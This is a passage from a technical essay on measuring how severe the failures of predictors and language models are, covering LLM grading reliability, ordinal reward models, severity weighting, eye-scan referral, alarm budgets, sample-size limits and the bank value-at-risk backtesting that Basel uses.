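Some of these differences may still come from the grading. In a pilot with 100 answers, a human agreed with only 22% of the language models' grades of 3 or more. Each answer was supposed to get two grades, but the second judge often failed on answers from small models. For one such model, only 95 of 4,000 answers have both grades.

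The count of 85 pairs has a more basic problem. Three people graded 519 answers from 15 of the models, about 35 per model. These grades can't provide slopes for the other six models, and there are too few of them to separate the 15. By the paper's formula, the standard error of b is at least b divided by the square root of the number of errors used. The human-graded slopes ranged from 0.72 to 1.27. Even if all 35 answers counted, the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest slopes would overlap, running from about 0.48 to 0.96 and from about 0.85 to 1.69.

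Wang also mentions human grades for 186,521 answers, but the appendix cited for them compares two sizes of the machine-graded test and describes no human grading. The slopes reported as human results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B are also identical to the machine-graded ones. The count of 31 is therefore safer to use.

Wang set pass marks for several checks in advance and reports the failures openly.

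| Check | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep their order by b on a 7-point scale (rank correlation) | above 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Models keep their order by b on a 5-point scale (rank correlation) | above 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Models keep their order after correction for harsh grading (rank correlation) | above 0.85 | 0.847 |
| Errors on easy questions predict which models make most severe errors on hard ones (rank correlation) | at least 0.75 | 0.44 |
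| The predicted number of severe errors is within a factor of 1.5 | 65% of models | 19% of models |

The third result missed only narrowly, but the first two are serious because a real difference in severity shouldn't disappear when the scale gets slightly coarser. The number of separated pairs also varied from 7 to 58 depending on how Wang combined the two judges' grades. Reporting the share of answers at or above a chosen grade, with a confidence interval, would be better than fitting a slope.

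The three human raters who graded the errors also sorted them by cause. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to recall a fact and none were inventions, while 39% of errors above grade 2 were inventions. This fits the earlier suggestion that the largest errors may have causes that are rare in a detector's training data.

### Reward margins without a common scale

Grades can also be used in training. A *reward model* scores a language model's answers so that the language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. It usually learns from pairs of answers, with labels that show only which answer people preferred. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used labels that also show how strong the preference was, from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better). Its ordinal reward model learns the cut-offs between these levels along with the rewards.

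They compared it with a standard model trained only on which answer was better. Both started from the same language model and used the same training data. An error here means the reward model gave the worse answer the higher reward, and the error margin is the difference between the two rewards.

| | Standard model | Ordinal model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 433 | 282 |
| Mean error margin | 3.827 | 0.501 |
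| Largest error margin, approximately | 20 | 2.5 |

The number of errors fell by 35% and the mean margin by 87%. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model's remaining errors are mostly close calls. However, the mean margin depends on the scale of the rewards, while the number of errors doesn't. If all of the standard model's rewards were divided by 7.6, its mean margin would shrink to the ordinal model's, but the standard model would still make the same 433 errors.

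The two models' reward scales probably differ. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the ordinal model's rewards and cut-offs can keep growing during training unless something limits them. They therefore add a penalty for large cut-offs, which also keeps the rewards small. The standard model has no cut-offs, so this penalty can't apply to it. Both models use the same S-shaped curve to turn reward differences into probabilities, so a smaller margin means a less confident mistake. But a model that is less confident about everything would also have smaller margins. A fairer test would divide each model's error margins by its typical margin on the pairs it ranks correctly.

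Another test by Afsharrad and colleagues does use a common scale. On 448 new pairs, the ordinal model's predicted preference level was off by 1.06 levels on average. The best of three other methods was off by 1.73 levels, after they fitted cut-offs to its finished rewards. This supports the claim that training on grades teaches a model something about size, though the improvement is by a smaller factor than the margins suggest.

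The result for the number of errors is also narrow, since it comes from one language model and one set of training data. The same ordinal method had the best average score on that benchmark in three of six combinations of model and data, while a simpler way of using the grades did better in the other three.

### When weighting changes little

Giving some errors more weight than others doesn't always change the result. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a system that answers questions about UK building standards, such as the required width of an escape stair. Each of the 150 questions has a safety weight of 1, 2 or 3. Applying these weights raised the error rate by only half a percentage point on average, and in 87 of 95 test runs the confidence interval for the change included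 zero.

A short calculation explains when this happens. Let wᵢ be the weight of question i, and let eᵢ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The weighted error rate is Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ, and so:

weighted error rate − plain error rate = covariance of w and e / mean of w

The covariance is zero if questions with high and low weights are equally likely to be answered wrongly. It is also small if the weights hardly vary. The mean weight in He's test was 2.57 out of 3, so even if every error had been on a question with the highest weight, the weighted error rate would have been only 1.17 times the plain one. Weighting can change the error rate much more in UtilityBench, where the highest weight is about 20 times the mean.

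He's result therefore doesn't show that severity is unimportant in building safety, since the weights may be too coarse to reveal a difference. The weights were also hard to assign consistently. A blind second rating gave the same weight to only 91 of the 150 questions, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.226.

When comparing failure predictors, an evaluator can report the mean cost of their misses in the same way as their mean size in metres.

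### Who sets the costs

The costs in UtilityBench come from language models, so Lei and colleagues checked them against people. They asked 25 master's and PhD students to make the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of costs was 0.71. The agreement went beyond broad differences between subject areas. When they shuffled the models' costs among questions from the same source 9,999 times, the correlation never reached 0.71.

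But UtilityAUC adds up the costs themselves, not their ranks, and this check doesn't show whether people would consider a cost of 100 fifty times as bad as a cost of 2. The largest costs matter most because a few of them can outweigh many small ones in the total.

Six of the seven language models that could serve as judges were also among the 20 under test. They judged questions rather than answers, so they couldn't directly favour themselves. But a model that overlooks a danger might rate the question as harmless and also answer it carelessly, which would make its mistakes look less serious than they are.

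Averaging over several judges makes grades more consistent. In Wang's study, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.66 for a single human grader and 0.85 for the average of three. For language models, it was 0.37 for one judge and 0.55 for the average of two. But averaging can't resolve disagreements about values or circumstances. A wrong answer to the same dosing question does much more harm if a parent acts on it at once than if a nurse checks it against the label. The judges in UtilityBench had to imagine a typical user, so a hospital should set its own costs for its own staff and patients.

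The evaluator also chooses the overall level of the costs. If every L were doubled and C stayed at 2, a model would need to be at least 40% sure before answering a question with the median cost, whereas under the original costs any guess would be worth giving. Raising C has the opposite effect. The ranking of the 20 models was fairly stable for values of C between 0.5 and 4, but it changed noticeably at 8 and a lot at 16 and above. Low values of C favour cautious models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and high values favour models that answer more, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

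Suppose a support desk handles the questions that a model refuses unnecessarily, and can take only a fixed number of them. Lei and colleagues prove that getting the most utility within this limit is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty C for each unnecessary refusal. The right C is the utility gained if the desk could take one more question, so C should be zero if the desk has time to spare and high if it is overloaded.

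## Scoring the worst misses under a limited number of alarms

Most systems, like the support desk, can respond to only a limited number of alarms. This limit, the *alarm budget*, is the number or share of outputs that people can review or the system can stop. A hospital may have enough doctors to check one scan in five, and passengers may tolerate one needless stop a month. The operator sets a single alarm level to fit the budget, so the predictor's performance at other levels hardly matters.

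An average over all levels can therefore favour the wrong predictor. Suppose 5 of 100 forecasts are failures. Detector J gives them the 11th to 15th highest alarm scores. Detector K gives three of them the three highest scores and the other two the lowest. J has an AUROC of 0.89 and K has 0.60. But with five alarms, J catches no failures and K catches three. With 15 alarms, J catches all five and K still catches three. AURC and AUGRC have the same problem.

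### Eye scans and a fixed number of referrals

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, report a case in which scoring by area and scoring at a single operating point lead to different conclusions. Their base model grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Grades 2 and 3 need treatment, so they call them critical and the other two safe. The system keeps the photographs with the highest confidence and refers the rest to a doctor.

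The paper's main measure is the *critical miss rate*, the share of critical cases that the model grades as safe, counting only the photographs it keeps. The paper reports this rate at 80% coverage, which leaves a fifth of the photographs for doctors, and also reports the area under its curve over all coverages. The table compares two scores for choosing referrals, both computed by running the model 30 times with random parts switched off. Entropy measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the grades. CBEC is high when probability shifts between a safe and a critical grade from run to run.

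| Score | Area over all coverages | Critical miss rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CBEC | 0.197 ± 0.012 | 0.316 ± 0.015 |
| Entropy | 0.249 ± 0.017 | 0.294 ± 0.014 |

CBEC had the lowest area of all ten scores in all 200 resamples of the test set, but entropy had a lower miss rate at 80% coverage. The margins of error for the two miss rates overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, a hospital that refers a fifth of its photographs has no reason to choose CBEC for its area. A figure caption in the paper describes CBEC as best at all coverages, which contradicts the reported miss rates.

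A second version of the model, which learns a range of plausible values for its parameters, gives a clearer warning about accuracy. One of the scores for this version looks only at the critical grades. For grade k, it computes:

Cₖ = variance of the grade's probability over the 30 runs / (2 × its mean probability)

The score is the larger of the two values for grades 2 and 3. Dividing by the mean matters because a rare grade has a low probability, which can't vary much. At 80% coverage, this score gave the lowest accuracy of all ten scores on the kept photographs (82.7%) but the lowest critical miss rate (30.2%). The model's ordinary confidence gave the highest accuracy (84.6%) and the highest critical miss rate (43.9%). About 70% of the photographs show no disease, so accuracy mostly reflects how the model does on healthy patients.

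However, the critical miss rate, like selective risk, leaves out the rejected cases, here the patients referred to a doctor. We can use the paper's figures to estimate how many of the 1,777 critical cases nobody catches.

| Referral by | Critical cases kept | Critical miss rate | Critical cases graded safe and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| no referrals | 1,777 | 36.9% | 655 |
| entropy | 1,029 | 40.1% | 413 |
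| mutual information | 1,183 | 33.9% | 401 |
| critical-grade score | 1,293 | 30.2% | 390 |

Mutual information measures how much the 30 runs disagree, regardless of which grades they disagree about. Referral by entropy gives a worse miss rate than no referral, even though it sends 242 of the 655 missed patients to a doctor. This is because it also refers many critical patients whom the model had graded correctly, and the miss rate is calculated only over critical patients who were not referred. The critical-grade score has a miss rate a quarter lower than entropy's, but it leaves only about 6% fewer patients undetected. When the number of referrals is fixed, the evaluator should divide the number of undetected patients by all critical cases, or just report that number.

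### Four measures for one budget

The eye study has two levels of severity, but error in metres allows finer measures. Suppose 20 forecasts have a total error of 80 metres, and an error above 2 metres counts as a failure. Twelve forecasts are successes, with errors totalling 10 metres. The other eight are failures, with errors of 2.5, 2.5, 3, 4, 6, 8, 14 and 30 metres. The predictor can raise at most four alarms.

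Detector E raises its alarms on the four smallest failures. Detector F raises them on the errors of 4, 6, 8 and 14 metres. Detector G flags the 30-metre error and raises its other three alarms on successes whose errors total 2 metres.

| | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of total error caught | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Recall, 2 to 5 metres | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
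| Recall, 5 to 10 metres | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Recall, above 10 metres | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Largest miss | 30 m | 30 m | 14 m |
| Mean of the two largest errors let through | 22 m | 16.5 m | 11 m |

The *share of total error caught* is the error of the flagged outputs divided by the error of all outputs. Four random alarms would catch 20% on average, and the best possible four would catch 72.5%. E does worse than random alarms by this measure, although all its alarms are correct.

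*Recall by severity band* shows which sizes of failure a detector misses. E catches every small failure and none of the others, which its overall recall of 50% doesn't show. Severity bands can't separate F from G on severe failures, because each catches one of two. The *largest miss* separates them, because F misses the 30-metre error and G catches it.

The last row is a *conditional value at risk*, which finance also calls expected shortfall. It is the average of the largest few per cent of errors, after the error of every flagged output is set to zero. The evaluator chooses the percentage. With 20 forecasts, the worst 10% are two forecasts. The worst 5% would be just the largest miss, and averaging all 20 values would give generalised risk in metres.

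The percentage has to refer to all outputs. If an evaluator instead averaged the worst quarter of the misses, the score with no detector would be 22 metres, the average of the worst two of eight misses. E's four correct alarms leave four misses, so its score would be the largest remaining error, 30 metres. E would score worse than no detector because it caught some failures.

F and G catch the same total error, so the choice between them depends on how harm grows with the size of the error. If a 14-metre error is already as bad as a 30-metre one, F is better because it catches two moderate failures. If the 30-metre error could kill someone and the others couldn't, G is better despite its 50% accuracy.

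### How much data a count needs

Failure counts are easier to estimate than mean error sizes, but estimating them can still take a lot of data. If a detector catches nine of ten severe failures, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 56% to 99.7%. The lower end is the recall at which the detector would catch nine or more of the ten 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the recall at which it would catch nine or fewer 2.5% of the time.

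| Severe failures in the test | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 56% to 99.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

If one forecast in 1,000 fails severely, collecting the failures in the first row takes about 10,000 forecasts, and collecting those in the second takes about 100,000. Comparing two detectors is just as hard. Suppose one detector catches nine of ten failures and a rival catches seven of those nine. They differ on only two failures, and if they were equally good, both differences would still favour the same detector half the time.

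A test without any severe failures also proves less than it seems to. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

highest rate consistent with no failures ≈ 3 / n

If the trials are independent, 3,000 without a severe failure only support the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Forecasts from the same few junctions provide less evidence than the same number from different roads.

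However large the failures are, halving the uncertainty of a rate takes four times as much data. The same holds for a mean if the variance is finite. For a power law with an exponent a between 1 and 2, halving the uncertainty of the mean takes about:

2^(a / (a − 1)) times as much data

The largest error grows with the size of the test. With an exponent of 1.5, a test eight times as large typically has a largest error four times as large, so that error's contribution to the mean falls only by half. With an exponent of 1.2, halving the contribution takes a test 64 times as large.

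The largest miss also tends to grow with the number of forecasts. A car fleet makes far more forecasts in a year than any test contains, so its largest miss will probably exceed the one in the test report. Conditional value at risk is more stable because it averages several errors, but those errors all come from the part of the distribution with the least data. The usual confidence intervals for a mean can be far too narrow here because, as Taleb points out, most standard statistical methods rely on theorems that assume thin tails.

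### What a cut-off throws away

Counts have a cost even when failures are not heavy-tailed, because turning a measured error into a yes or no discards information. Suppose the logarithms of the error sizes follow a bell curve with a known spread, and an engineer wants to know whether a software update has made all errors larger by the same factor. The engineer could average the logarithms, or count the errors above the failure threshold. If a share p of the errors exceeds the threshold and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, the count provides this fraction of the information:

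φ² / (p(1 − p))

| Share of outputs that are failures | Information kept by the count | Data needed to match the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times as much |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times as much |
| 1% | 7% | 14 times as much |

A threshold in the middle of the data loses about a third of the information, while one that only 1 output in 100 exceeds loses nearly all of it. Safety thresholds are usually exceeded about this rarely.

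This is consistent with the argument for counts because the two calculations answer different questions. The average of the logarithms is precise because it uses thousands of ordinary errors, but it relies on the bell curve to relate them to the rare large ones. If the large errors have separate causes, the ordinary errors are a poor guide to them, and the engineer has a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A count of severe failures is less precise but needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

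### Counts that keep some of the size

The simplest compromise between a single threshold and a plain average is to count misses at several severity levels, such as 2, 5 and 10 metres. Each count gives a rate with an ordinary confidence interval. Together, the counts give a minimum for the total missed error, because each miss is at least as large as the highest level it exceeds. F has four misses above 2 metres, and one of them also exceeds 5 and 10 metres, so its missed errors must add up to at least 2 + 2 + 2 + 10 = 16 metres. This minimum is below the true total of 38 metres because the counts can't distinguish a 30-metre error from one just above 10 metres. The highest level will usually have the fewest cases and the widest interval.

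A capped loss, which treats all errors above a limit as equal to it, also makes the mean easier to estimate. With a cap of B metres and n independent outputs, the average capped loss has a 95% margin of error of at most:

B × √(ln 40 / (2n))

For a cap of 10 metres and 10,000 forecasts, this is 0.14 metres, however heavy the tail is. But the cap can change which detector looks better. In the example with 20 forecasts, F and G both let through 48 metres in total. With a cap of 10 metres, the totals are 28 for F and 44 for G, because F's 30-metre miss now counts as only 10. Setting the cap low just to get narrower intervals would therefore hide the failures that matter most.

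Another option is to collect severe cases on purpose, from simulation, staged tests or past accidents. A hundred such cases are enough to put a recall of 90% between 82% and 95%, without 100,000 ordinary forecasts. This gives up any direct knowledge of how often severe failures happen. An evaluator needs that rate to work out the number of misses in use:

severe misses per million outputs = severe failures per million outputs × (1 − recall)

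A predictor with 90% recall misses 100 severe failures per million outputs if one output in 1,000 fails severely, and ten if one in 10,000 does. The collected cases may also differ from those that arise in use, which would make the recall wrong too.

The missing rate is hard to get from public records of accidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles from a database that relies on media reports. They point out that such databases can't measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often incidents go unreported. News coverage also favours dramatic cases over minor ones. In California, companies must report collisions involving self-driving cars and the state publishes the miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate rates per mile. Few other uses of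 AI have records like these.

### Counting breaches in banks

Bank supervisors have faced the same choice for decades. A bank's *value at risk* is an estimate of the daily loss that the bank will exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. A day with a larger loss is called a breach and corresponds to a miss. In its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Basel Committee told national supervisors to count breaches over the latest 250 trading days and sort banks into three zones by that count.

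| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier for the bank's required capital |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 |

The Basel Committee chose to count breaches because counts are simple and need few assumptions, mainly that the days are independent, but it acknowledged their limits. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more breaches, which puts it outside the green zone. A model whose losses exceed the limit on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. No single cut-off keeps both kinds of mistake rare, so the framework has a yellow zone, where supervisors can ask for more evidence and consider the size of the breaches. The framework describes losses far above the limit as a greater concern than losses just above it, but gives no formula for the difference.

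In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1999) proposed scoring each day whose loss exceeds the limit as 1 plus the square of the excess, and every other day as 0. He simulated 250 trading days 1,000 times and checked how often a wrong model scored worse than the true one.

| True returns | Wrong model | Worse by count | Worse by size-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve with a quarter less variance | 94.4% | 99.7% |
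| Heavier tails | Bell curve with the correct variance | 69.8% | 97.4% |
| Heavier tails | Heavier tails, spread estimated from past returns | 5.1% | 10.7% |
| Bell curve | Bell curve with half as much variance again | 0% | 0% |

The second row is most relevant to failure predictors, because there the wrong model underestimates how bad the worst days are. The size-adjusted score identifies the wrong model far more often than the count does. Part of this gap comes from ties, because two models often have the same number of breaches in 250 days, and Lopez credits a score only when the wrong model does strictly worse on it.

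In the last row, the wrong model is too cautious and has fewer breaches, so neither score ever identifies it. Lopez finds this acceptable for a supervisor who worries only about too little capital. Someone evaluating failure predictors this way would likewise miss false alarms, but fixing the number of alarms removes this problem.

The heavier tails in the table are also mild compared with those in the earlier calculations. They follow a t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has a tail exponent of 6. If the exponent were 2 or less, the squared excess would have an infinite mean, and the average score would not converge as the sample grew.

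An example from Lopez shows both the value and the danger of scoring misses by size. He simulated five periods of 250 days and applied three models, including the one that had generated the data. In the fourth period, one loss was more than twice the limit set by the correct model.

| | Correct model | Model based on the last 500 days | Bell curve with recent spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches, fourth period | 1 | 1 | 6 |
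| Size-adjusted score, fourth period | 200 | 71 | 244 |
| Breaches, all five periods | 8 | 28 | 25 |
| Size-adjusted score, all five periods | 222 | 639 | 309 |

In the fourth period, all three models passed two standard statistical tests based on breaches. Their size-adjusted scores were all high enough to alert a supervisor, which Lopez counts as an advantage because something extraordinary had happened. But the correct model also triggered an alert, and a single day made it score worse than the model based on the last 500 days. Over all five periods, the correct model scored best on both measures.

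The Basel Committee now lists the 1996 framework as superseded. Its newer rules replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so required capital now depends on the size of losses beyond the limit. In a year of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5% is only about six days, which is very little data for checking an average. Supervisors still test the models by counting breaches, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* extends this backtesting to individual trading desks.
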